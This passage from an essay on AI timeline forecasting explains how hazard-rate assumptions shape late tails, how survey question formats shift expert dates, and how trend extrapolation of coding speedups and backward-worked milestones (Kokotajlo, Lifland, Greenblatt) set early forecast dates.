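- how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without human help
- whether current training methods can produce certain abilities, such as original insight, at all
- how much training on checkable tasks like coding improves AI at messier work
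- whether automated research would stall for lack of computing power

Someone who can't answer these questions should average over the possible answers. The early dates will then come mostly from the favourable answers and the late dates from the unfavourable ones.

Forecasters who distrust their own models end up doing something similar. Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident, partly because of factors nobody had thought of, and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The 90% date in the final forecast was January 2050, roughly fifteen years later than the model's. The final figures imply a yearly chance of about 24% until 2030, 13% from 2030 to 2035, and 4.5% from 2035 to 2050.

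Lifland had made a similar adjustment in December 2025. With Lifland's settings, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median for the same milestone at late 2030 and the 90% date at 2062. To allow for errors in the model and possible shortages of data, Lifland moved the median by less than two years, to mid-2032, and the 90% date by 23 years, to 2085.

### Davidson's yearly trials

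*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to apply this reasoning to AI. Davidson asked what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and had learned only how much effort was going into the field and that it had not yet produced AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

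Each year of AI research counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The oldest way to estimate that chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. With 64 failures by 2020, the chance for the next year was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 20%. But the same rule applied in 1956 gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, and ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly.

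Davidson therefore chose a lower starting chance, using the record of other ambitious technologies as a guide. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, the expected chance after n failures is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how fast failure changes the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2022) gives an example. Starting from 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the chance to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. A high v suits someone who was already fairly sure how hard the problem was.

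Davidson's central starting chance was 1/300 with v = 1, so 64 failures reduced it to 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving 363/379, or 96%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

The same cancellation gives the chance of m further failures as 363 / (363 + m). This puts the 10% date 40 years after 2020, the median 363 years after, and the 90% date 3,267 years after. Each date is nine times as far from 2020 as the one before, so the gap between the median and the 90% date is nine times the gap between the 10% date and the median. With v = 1, this ratio is the same for any starting chance. For a known constant hazard, it is 2.7. The year 5287 is not a useful date for planning, but the calculation shows how much of a late tail can come just from not knowing the success rate.

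Davidson also defined a trial in other ways. When a trial was a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8%. When it was a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system, the estimate rose to 15%. Faster growth means more trials per year. Tripling the largest system's computing power in a year amounts to about 110 trials, while increasing it by 50% amounts to about 41. If growth slowed, the yearly chance of AGI would fall both because there would be fewer trials and because each trial looks less promising after so many failures.

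Davidson combined the three kinds of trial with an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with other reasonable choices giving 1% to 18%. The chance by 2100 was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. According to Epoch AI, the combined curve reached 10% in about 2044 and reached neither 50% nor 90% before 2100.

These figures are out of date. The method deliberately ignores how close AI has come to the goal, which Davidson listed as a weakness. In 2021 this seemed to make the near-term chances too high, because AI was so far from AGI, but now it makes them much too low. In October 2026, 80,000 Hours, which does count recent progress, put the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. The argument about the tail still holds, because someone who starts from a much higher hazard but doesn't know its true value should still lower their estimate after each failure.

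### When the late side is short

Right skew is not guaranteed, because a hazard that rises over time shortens the late tail. If we reverse the earlier example, so that the chance of arrival is 3% a year for five years and 10% a year afterwards, the 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 3.5, 10.1 and 25 years away. The median is almost the same as with the falling hazard, but the 90% date is 38 years earlier.

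A hazard that keeps rising can remove the skew altogether. With the median fixed at 12 years, the dates are:

| How the hazard changes | 10% date (years away) | 90% date (years away) | Late gap ÷ early gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays constant | 1.8 | 39.9 | 2.7 |
| rises in proportion to time | 4.7 | 21.9 | 1.3 |
| rises with the square of time | 6.4 | 17.9 | 1.1 |
| rises with the cube of time | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.9 |

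AI progress could speed up if AI does more and more of the research. 80,000 Hours thinks this feedback loop might compress three to five years of algorithmic progress into less than one. Lifland and colleagues expect progress to look exponential for some time, then speed up as the Automated Coder milestone approaches.

A forecaster who expects feedback to bring transformative AI soon can still have a late 90% date, unless they are very confident that the feedback will work. Suppose they give an 80% chance that it works and brings transformative AI within ten years, and a 20% chance that it fails and leaves a hazard of 3% a year. The late tail then consists entirely of cases where feedback failed. To reach 90%, transformative AI must arrive in half of those cases, which takes about 23 years at 3% a year. If the forecaster's confidence in the feedback were above 90%, the 90% date would be within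 ten years.

In the AI Futures Project's simulations, early automation of coding also tends to go with faster progress afterwards. Kokotajlo doubts this link and suspects that late automation might be followed by extremely fast progress, because so much computing power would have built up by then. That would shorten the time after automation in the late scenarios, but not the long wait before it.

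Skew can also be small when the work consists of many known steps. If twelve steps must be done in a row, each with a constant hazard and an average length of one year, the 10%, 50% and 90% dates for finishing all of them are 7.8, 11.7 and 16.6 years away. The late gap is only 1.3 times the early one because fast steps often offset slow ones. This holds only if the steps are independent, which they would not be if, for example, a shortage of chips delayed all of them at once.

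Predicting the arrival date also requires knowing how many steps are left. Davidson examined models in which AGI needs several steps in sequence. The yearly chance of AGI started very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. After a few decades it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because by then only one step might have remained. Events on a schedule involve little uncertainty. A comet's return, for example, depends on its orbit, and an error in measuring the orbit can make the prediction too early as easily as too late.

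A constant hazard therefore suits a forecaster who is waiting for a discovery that could come at any time and has no reason to think the search will speed up or slow down. A rising hazard suits a forecaster who can list the remaining steps, or who is more than 90% sure that AI will accelerate its own development. A falling hazard suits one who thinks the current surge of investment will either succeed or run into limits.

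As of late 2026, a hazard that rises and then falls seems the most plausible of these for transformative AI. AI is taking over more of its own research, which should raise the yearly chance of arrival over the next few years. If that hasn't produced transformative AI by the early 2030s, slower growth in chips and staff should lower the chance again. A chance of 3% a year for two years, 12% for the next five and 3% after that puts the 10%, 50% and 90% dates 2.3, 7 and 60 years away. Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder, counted from December 2025, were about 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years away. A few years of high hazard followed by a return to a low one are therefore enough to produce a real forecaster's late tail, though the match doesn't prove that Lifland reasoned this way.

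## Asking for years or asking for probabilities

A forecaster can read the cumulative curve in two directions. A fixed-probabilities question, such as "By what year is there a 90% chance?", calls for a year, while a fixed-years question, such as "What is the chance within 40 years?", calls for a probability. Someone with a finished curve in mind would give matching answers, because a 50% date of 2040 means the same thing as a 50% chance by 2040. Most people don't have a finished curve and work out an answer when they hear the question, and their answer depends on which type of question it is.

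### One format for each half of the sample

Grace and colleagues tested for this in their 2023 survey, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025. They randomly assigned about half the researchers to give years and half to give probabilities, and kept each researcher on the same format throughout the survey to avoid confusion. The HLMI question drew 1,714 answers. With groups that large, the two halves should hold much the same beliefs, so a big difference between their answers almost certainly comes from how the question was asked.

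The raw answers, which Adamczewski lists, differ a lot. The median 10%, 50% and 90% dates given earlier for HLMI (5, 20 and 50 years away) came from the researchers who answered with years. Those who answered with probabilities gave median chances of 10%, 30% and 50% that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Both groups thus supply a 10% date and a 50% date. The 10% date is 2028 for the group that answered with years and 2033 for the group that answered with probabilities, a difference of five years. The 50% dates are 2043 and 2063, a difference of twenty. In both cases, the date from the group that answered with probabilities is twice as far from 2023.

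If we draw straight lines between the three points from the first group, we can compare the groups at the same years:

| By | Chance of HLMI (answers in years) | Chance of HLMI (answers in probabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 23% | 10% |
| 2043 | 50% | 30% |
| 2063 | 77% | 50% |

A government planning for the 2060s would draw quite different conclusions from these two columns. HLMI has probably arrived by then according to the first column, but has only about an even chance of having arrived according to the second.

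The group that answered with probabilities could not give a 90% date because their question stopped at 40 years, so we have to extrapolate from their answers. The group that answered with years put the 90% date at 2073. If the probability group's date were also twice as far away, it would be 2123. If instead the yearly chance of HLMI stayed where it was between years 20 and 40, the date would be about 2159. The chance of no HLMI falls from 70% to 50% over those twenty years, which implies a yearly chance of about 1.7%, and at that rate it takes another 96 years to fall from 50% to 10%.

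The two sets of medians also imply different patterns in the hazard rate over time. In the answers given as years, the yearly chance rises from about 2% in the first five years to 4% in the next fifteen and 5% after that. In the answers given as probabilities, it rises from 1% in the first decade to 2.5% in the second, then falls to 1.7%. These are medians from separate questions, and neither pattern necessarily reflects any one researcher's view, but it is worrying that the wording can determine whether the hazard appears to rise or fall.

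The shift appears among both late and early forecasters, so it isn't caused by a few unusual people. Among those who expected HLMI relatively late (later than 85% of their group), the 10% date was 20 years away when they answered with years and 40 when they answered with probabilities. Among those who expected it relatively early, the 50% date was 7 years away in the first format and 10 in the second.

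The two ways of asking also produce different answers about much more familiar work. Adamczewski looks at when machines could replace retail salespeople. About 85% of the researchers who answered with years put their 50% date at 2043 or earlier. Of those who answered with probabilities, only about half gave a chance of 50% or more by 2043.

### How much the format moves the published dates

Grace and colleagues found the same effect in 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found it again among 296 researchers, most of them surveyed in late 2019. Researchers who answered with years gave timelines 57% shorter than those who answered with probabilities, which would turn 40 years into 17. In a statistical model that also included the researchers' backgrounds and other features of the survey, the question format was the only significant predictor of how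 soon someone expected human-level AI.

After fitting a curve to each person's answers in 2023, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away (2040) in one format and 34 years away (2057) in the other. The published date of 2047 lies between them. The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13 years by which the published date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. That movement was real, since even the later 2023 date was earlier than the combined date from 2022. But a reader who compared a 2022 survey in one format with a 2023 survey in the other could easily have missed it or thought it was twice as large.

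The newest figures come from the next survey in the series, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024. It put the 50% date for HLMI at 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). According to the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts has kept all its question formats from one survey to the next because it knows that answers depend on them. The 2042 date is therefore presumably another blend of an earlier year and a later one.

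### A survey that asked only for years

Older surveys often used a single format. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. The recipients were people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on general AI, members of a Greek AI association, and a hundred of the most cited authors in the field. The definition of high-level machine intelligence was looser than the later HLMI; it required only that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For each probability, respondents picked a year from 2012 to 5000 or ticked "never".

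| Probability | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation | Ticked "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 years | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 years | 4.1% |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 years | 16.5% |

The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their mean. It grows by a factor of about 2.6 at each step, so respondents disagreed far more about the 90% date than about the 10% date. A few extreme answers can inflate it. If one person chose the year 5000 and 141 others all chose 2100, the standard deviation would be about 240 years. The medians of the four groups are less sensitive to such answers, but they also get further apart at each step. They ranged from 2020 to 2024 for the 10% date, from 2040 to 2050 for the 50% date, and from 2065 to 2093 for the 90% date.

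The median 10% date, 2022, passed without a machine that met the definition. Good 10% dates usually pass this way, so this is very little evidence of whether 2040 and 2075 were good answers.

A weakness of asking for years is that someone who puts the chance of such AI ever arriving below 90% has no 90% date to give. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 of the 170 people ticked "never" for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, and if they also left them out of the median, 2075 is too early. The median for all 170 people would be at about the 60th percentile of those who named a year.

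Even with the "never" box, the years question may have discouraged people from expressing doubt. In an earlier question about which research approaches would help create such a machine, 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who believes that should tick "never" for all three probabilities, but only 1.2% ticked it for the 10% date.

When people type in a number of years, a few very large answers can raise the mean far above the median. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. The respondents who entered enormous numbers may have meant "never".

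In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem by asking its panel a two-part question. Panelists gave their ceiling first, so nobody had to invent a date for something they doubted would happen.

### Producing a range and judging one

Psychologists have studied a similar difference with questions whose answers are known. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), by Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin, compared two tasks. In one, people produced a range they thought had a certain chance of containing a quantity, such as the population of a country. In the other, they saw a range and judged how likely it was to contain the quantity. People who produced ranges were badly overconfident, because the truth fell outside far more often than they had allowed for. When people judged ranges, the overconfidence almost disappeared.

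*The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) suggests that people recall a few relevant cases and treat them as if they represented all the others. This does little harm when people estimate the probability that a given range contains the answer, but it makes the ranges they come up with themselves too narrow.

Suppose, for example, that someone remembers how long four technologies took to arrive, and uses the shortest and longest times as a range for a fifth. If the fifth is a similar case, its time is equally likely to take any of the five places from shortest to longest. The range therefore has only a 60% chance of containing it, even though it contains all four remembered cases. With n remembered cases the chance is (n − 1) / (n + 1), so even nine cases give only 80%. But if someone else chooses the range, the person can estimate its probability by counting the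 share of remembered cases that fall inside it. That share may be wrong on any one occasion, but it is right on average, however few cases they remember.

Forecasters asked for 10% and 90% dates have to produce a range, while those asked for the chance of arrival by a given year are doing something closer to judging one. This is some reason to trust the probabilities more than the dates in the late tail, and to suspect that a 90% date of 2073 was too early.

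But this explanation fits only half of the gap in the AI surveys. If producing a range merely made it too narrow, the researchers who answered with years should have given a later 10% date as well as an earlier 90% date. Their 10% date was also earlier, 2028 compared with 2033 for those who answered with probabilities, so something else must also have made all their dates earlier. One guess, which the surveys can't confirm, is that a question about years leads people to imagine AI arriving and think about how long that would take, while a question about probabilities reminds them that it may not happen.

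Nobody has shown which format is more accurate for AI. HLMI has not arrived, so the answers can't be checked yet, and the psychological experiments asked about facts that someone could look up. Grace and colleagues think the size of the effect suggests that even the average answer to any one question may be a poor guide.

The survey's nearer milestones could partly test which format is more accurate. Researchers forecast 39 specific tasks in both formats, including building a payment processing site from scratch and folding laundry, and expected most to be feasible within ten years. But if AI progressed faster than researchers expected, the format with the earlier dates would score better on these tasks even if it gave worse 90% dates. One format might well be better for 10% dates and the other for 90% dates.

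### Dividing the future into periods

Some surveys offer a list of periods instead. Müller and Bostrom reprint a 2006 poll from a Dartmouth College conference that marked fifty years of AI research. It asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 18% chose one of the three periods within the next 50 years, 41% chose "more than 50 years", and 41% chose "never". In the 2012–2013 survey, only 4.1% ticked "never" for the 50% date. The two surveys had different respondents and definitions, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the list.

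Controlled experiments show that such lists affect the probabilities people give. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked people to divide 100% among a list of possibilities, and varied how the list split them up. Answers leaned towards equal shares for each item. Fox and Clemen suggested that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed some.

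For AI dates, the periods on the list can therefore change the late tail. Compare these two:

- by 2030, 2031–2035, 2036–2040, 2041–2050, after 2050 or never
- by 2030, 2031–2050, 2051–2100, after 2100 or never

Dividing the probability equally among the options would put 20% after 2050 on the first list and 50% on the second. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability after 2050 is 35% but gives an answer halfway between that belief and the equal share. They would answer 27.5% with the first list and 42.5% with the second. Their stated chance of arrival by 2050 would therefore be 72.5% with the first list and 57.5% with the second, although their knowledge of AI hasn't changed.

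A fixed-years question also divides the future into periods. Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years creates four, the last being everything after year 40. Spreading probability equally across them would give cumulative chances of 25%, 50% and 75%. The median researcher gave lower chances of 10%, 30% and 50%, which imply later arrival. If researchers were drawn towards equal shares, the bias made their answers earlier than their beliefs, so it can't explain why answers in probabilities come out later than answers in years.

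### Percentages and odds

The format in which people state a probability matters most when the probability is tiny. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* reports the results of a 2023 study in which the institute asked college-educated members of the public about the risk of human extinction. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X".

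AI Impacts notes that the people in the study who answered with odds had also seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, so either the examples or the odds could have lowered their answers. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, knows of only one study with this result, and says the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones. Grace also argues that people who think hard about AI risk will have come across other small probabilities to compare it with, yet AI researchers who have thought a lot about the risk rate it as high as other researchers do, or somewhat higher.

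A researcher who helped write the institute's later expert panel report sees the result as a problem with measuring low probabilities, not a general effect of wording. If that is right, 10% and 90% dates are fairly safe, since "one in ten" is easy to picture. But forecasters should be careful with figures below about 1%, such as the chance that transformative AI arrives next month. At least 15% of the researchers who gave probabilities in 2023 put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 0%. Some may have meant one in 300 and others one in a million. The difference doesn't affect a 10% date, but it would matter a lot to anyone multiplying such figures together or betting on them. Writing a small probability as both 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 is an easy way to catch mistakes.

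### Answering in both formats

Because each researcher saw only one format, the surveys can't show how people respond when they notice that their own answers conflict. A single forecaster can find out by answering both ways:

1. Write down the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. "None before 2100" is an acceptable answer.
2. A few days later, without looking at those dates, write down the chance of arrival by each of four or five fixed years, from a few years ahead up to 2100.
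3. Put both sets of answers on one chart and find the years where they differ most.
4. Look for the reason for each gap.
5. Settle on one curve, and read the final dates from it.

Suppose a forecaster first gives 10%, 50% and 90% dates of 2029, 2034 and 2050. Later they give an 8% chance by 2030, 40% by 2035, 70% by 2050 and 85% by 2100. The two sets of answers differ most for 2050, where the chance is 90% in the first set and 70% in the second.

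They ask themselves why they named 2050 as their 90% date when they put the probability by then at only 70%. When they named the date, they had pictured AI research going slowly but had forgotten that governments might ban it for decades or that present methods might fail. They still think both are possible, so they keep the 70%. They also keep the 85% for 2100, which means they have no 90% date this century.

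The gap in 2030 has a different cause. The forecaster wrote 8% because 2030 felt too soon, but they can't name an obstacle that would justify the lower figure. Using the urn comparison, they find that arrival by the end of 2030 matches a 10% chance, so 2030 becomes their 10% date.

The forecaster's dates gave a median of 2034, but their probabilities imply one of about 2040. Winman, Hansson and Juslin proposed settling such cases by adjusting a range until the probability the person assigns to it matches the target probability. The forecaster can do the same with a single year. They think arrival is less likely than not by 2035 and more likely than not by 2040, so they try years in between. They find arrival by 2037 as likely as not, so 2037 is their median.

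Their final forecast is a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2037 and 85% by 2100. Averaging the two sets of answers would have been quicker, but it would have given about 80% for 2050, which accounts for only half of what they had forgotten. Averaging makes sense only if they have looked for a reason for the gap between the answers and found none, and then they should publish the gap along with the result.

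## Setting the 10% date

For an event that might be only a few years away, a forecaster can usually find a trend that is already heading towards it and use that trend to set the 10% date:

1. Choose a trend that ought to reach some recognisable level when the event happens.
2. Choose the level that counts as arrival.
3. Vary the starting value, the growth rate and the arrival level over the values that seem plausible, and work out a date for each combination.
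4. Decide how likely each combination is, and find the date by which the earliest tenth of the probability has arrived.
5. Describe what the world would look like a year before that date, and ask whether it is heading that way.

Choosing the level can be harder than choosing the trend. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project mainly used time horizon to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI that a company would choose to keep over its software engineers. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. If time horizon doubles every four months, as he then estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite time horizon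 corresponded to an Automated Coder, and they gave most weight to a different trend whose end point they found easier to judge.

### A model with three numbers

That trend is the coding speedup, or how many times faster AI makes the software engineers at leading AI companies. A speedup of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the gain from AI is the speedup minus one. The model assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate until the speedup reaches the arrival level. If S is the speedup now, A is the arrival level and d is the doubling time, then

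time to arrival = d × log₂((A − 1) / (S − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an arrival level of 20. The gain, which is the speedup minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts arrival in May 2028 when counted from August 2026.

The present speedup is very uncertain. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, from a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Staff at AI companies report much higher figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they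 would have without AI. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, such a figure, taken literally, implies that the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could magically fit four hours of work into one.

Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though the company itself thinks this overstates the true gain. In July, METR (2026) showed that the rise could have come from two very different situations. AI might have made coding at least 23 times faster while other work held researchers back, or only modestly faster while researchers spent nearly all their time coding. A 23-fold speedup would exceed Kokotajlo's arrival level, yet Anthropic still employed its engineers. Anyone using the model therefore has to decide whether "speedup"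 covers only writing code or an engineer's whole job, and use the same meaning for the starting value and the arrival level.

The doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, which is the speedup minus 1, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time will still be right, though the starting value will be too high. But the two surveys weren't quite alike, since the earlier one covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool.

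The arrival level of 20 is partly a judgement. The project's full model gives 32, but it leaves out the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people. A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection: even an enormous speedup doesn't show that AI can work without engineers, because it multiplies what engineers produce, which is zero when there are none. This seems right, so evidence of AI finishing whole projects alone should count for more than a high speedup.

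The table shows Kokotajlo's case alongside a faster and a slower one. The 8-month doubling time in the slow case is only an illustration.

| Case | Speedup now | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time to arrival | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| Central | 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Slow | 1.04 | 8 months | 8.9 | 71 months | July 2032 |

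The fast case comes 12 months before the central case, and the slow case comes 50 months after it. Much of this asymmetry comes from the starting speedup. Compared with the gain from a speedup of 2, the gain from a speedup of 4 is three times as large, and the gain from a speedup of 1.04 is one twenty-fifth as large. The trend needs more than four extra doublings to make up for that smaller starting gain.

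The arrival level matters much less than the starting speedup or the doubling time. With the other numbers at Kokotajlo's medians, raising the level from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Lengthening the doubling time to 8 months adds 13 months, and lowering the starting speedup to 1.04 adds 23 months. A forecaster with limited time should therefore focus on estimating the present speedup and how fast it grows, at least when the trend is exponential.

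### From a fast case to a 10% date

The fast case may be earlier than the 10% date, because it needs both a high starting value and fast growth. Suppose a forecaster gives each fast value a 20% chance, each central value 60% and each slow value 20%, and treats the starting value and the doubling time as independent. The fast case then has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2). The next earliest combination, a speedup of 4 that doubles its gain every 5 months, has a 12% chance and takes 13 months. It brings the total to 16%, so the 10% date is September 2027.

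The two inputs are probably related. If AI gave engineers little help in 2025, a high speedup in 2026 means the gain has been growing fast. If the fast values always occurred together, the fast case would have a 20% chance and the 10% date would be May 2027, four months earlier.

The forecaster can now check this date against evidence from the year before. If the gain doubles every 5 months and the speedup reaches 20 in September 2027, the speedup should have been about 4.6 in September 2026. Anthropic's staff were already reporting a speedup of about 4 in March, but METR's study of developers had found no more than 1.2. Someone who trusts the staff reports can keep the date or move it earlier, while someone who trusts the study should move it later.

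Kokotajlo's actual 10% date in August was January 2027, earlier than either of these, and the median was November 2027. With the gain doubling every three months, the simple model would give January 2027 only if the speedup were already about 7. But Kokotajlo's forecast came from a fuller model, in which the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the work. Kokotajlo also considered trends in time horizon and in the leading AI company's revenue, and compared events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. Progress at about 75% of the scenario's speed would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027.

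The three trends gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is only modest evidence, since the same person chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Newer evidence makes the August inputs look slow. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI (as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. If we set the speedup to 12 in the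 simple model and keep Kokotajlo's other numbers, the Automated Coder is about four months away.

A twelvefold gain in productivity can be consistent with progress that has only doubled, because research also depends on computing power and good ideas. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying a speedup from AI of that size. Still, the figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews about productivity in general, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure is a good reason to allow for higher starting values, but a weak reason to replace 2 with 12.

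Kokotajlo's August inputs had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%, which suggests that even this early tail contained too little probability.

A forecaster should try extrapolating different trends, as well as varying the numbers within each one. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, for which a company would give up its human researchers. Extrapolating staff reports of their own speedup gave mid-2028, while extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027. Among runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate for November, the median was February 2027, but it was later among runs that also matched a smaller speedup in May. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 without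 a deliberate slowdown. TheZvi put the chance somewhat below 50%, and warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move such dates a lot.

All of these trends might also be poor guides to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers. In OpenAI's internal data on real work, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's benchmark implied. METR's findings about Anthropic could still hold, since they concern a different company and measure, but a forecaster should give some weight to slower trends even when setting the early date.

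### Automated coding is not transformative AI

The coding model forecasts when AI will automate software engineering, but it doesn't directly forecast when AI will double the rate of technological progress or take over most other work. To get a 10% date for transformative AI, the forecaster has to add the time between automated software engineering and transformative AI. Adding an early estimate of that time to an early estimate of the coding date gives the wrong answer.

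Suppose that automating coding is equally likely to take any whole number of years from 1 to 10, and that the step from there to transformative AI independently has the same odds. Each stage has a 10% chance of taking one year, but the chance that both do is only 1%, so two years away is the 1% date for transformative AI. Of the 100 equally likely combinations, ten add up to five years or less, so the 10% date is five years away.

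If the stages always took the same time as each other, the 10% date would be two years away. The actual 10% date is probably somewhere in between, because AI that automates coding sooner than expected is likely to speed up the research that follows. Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes a similar effect for medians. Greenblatt's median dates for AI that could replace the people doing AI research and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything were 3.5 years apart. But the median time from the first to the second, if the first came before 2035, was only about 1.75 years. Subtracting one median from the other therefore tends to overestimate the length of the second stage.

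### Greenblatt's 6% for early 2027

A forecaster can start from a proposed date and work backwards instead of extrapolating a trend forwards. Greenblatt did this in a November 2025 Redwood Research essay on Anthropic's prediction. That March, Anthropic had told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Greenblatt took "powerful AI" to mean, among other things, AI that can do virtually all AI research without human help, and gave it about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

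Anthropic hadn't said what should happen in the meantime, so Greenblatt worked it out. In the scenario of *AI 2027*, AI of roughly this ability arrives in September 2027. Greenblatt judged that by October 2025 the real world had got only as far as the scenario's June 2025, which left 27 months of the scenario to go. Finishing by March 2027 meant fitting them into 17, so each stage had to take about 60% as long. The result was a list of milestones:

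| Date | What should have happened for "powerful AI" to arrive by March 2027 |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers about 1.3 times faster |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times faster; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times faster; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times faster; AI usually completes tasks that take many months |
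| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt then compared the list with existing trends. METR's trend implied that by the end of 2026, AI would complete 16-hour benchmark tasks about half the time, and Greenblatt expected it to do worse on real tasks inside AI companies. This performance would fall far short of automating all research engineering. Greenblatt expected AI in December 2026 to roughly match the list's milestone for March 2026. Even if AI automated engineering by December, Greenblatt thought powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not, because the remaining research skills might take another one to four years.

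Greenblatt thought the strongest objection was that AI had barely been able to work as a software engineer eighteen months earlier and might improve as much again in the next eighteen. Greenblatt had some sympathy with this, and gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineering more than ten times faster by the end of 2026. That fits the 6% reasonably well, since the chance of powerful AI would be about that if a bit under half of those cases led to it within a few months.

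A list like this also lets a forecaster decide in advance how to react. Greenblatt wrote that if events met the June 2026 milestones, the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise to perhaps 15%. Greenblatt's 10% date would then be slightly before early 2027.

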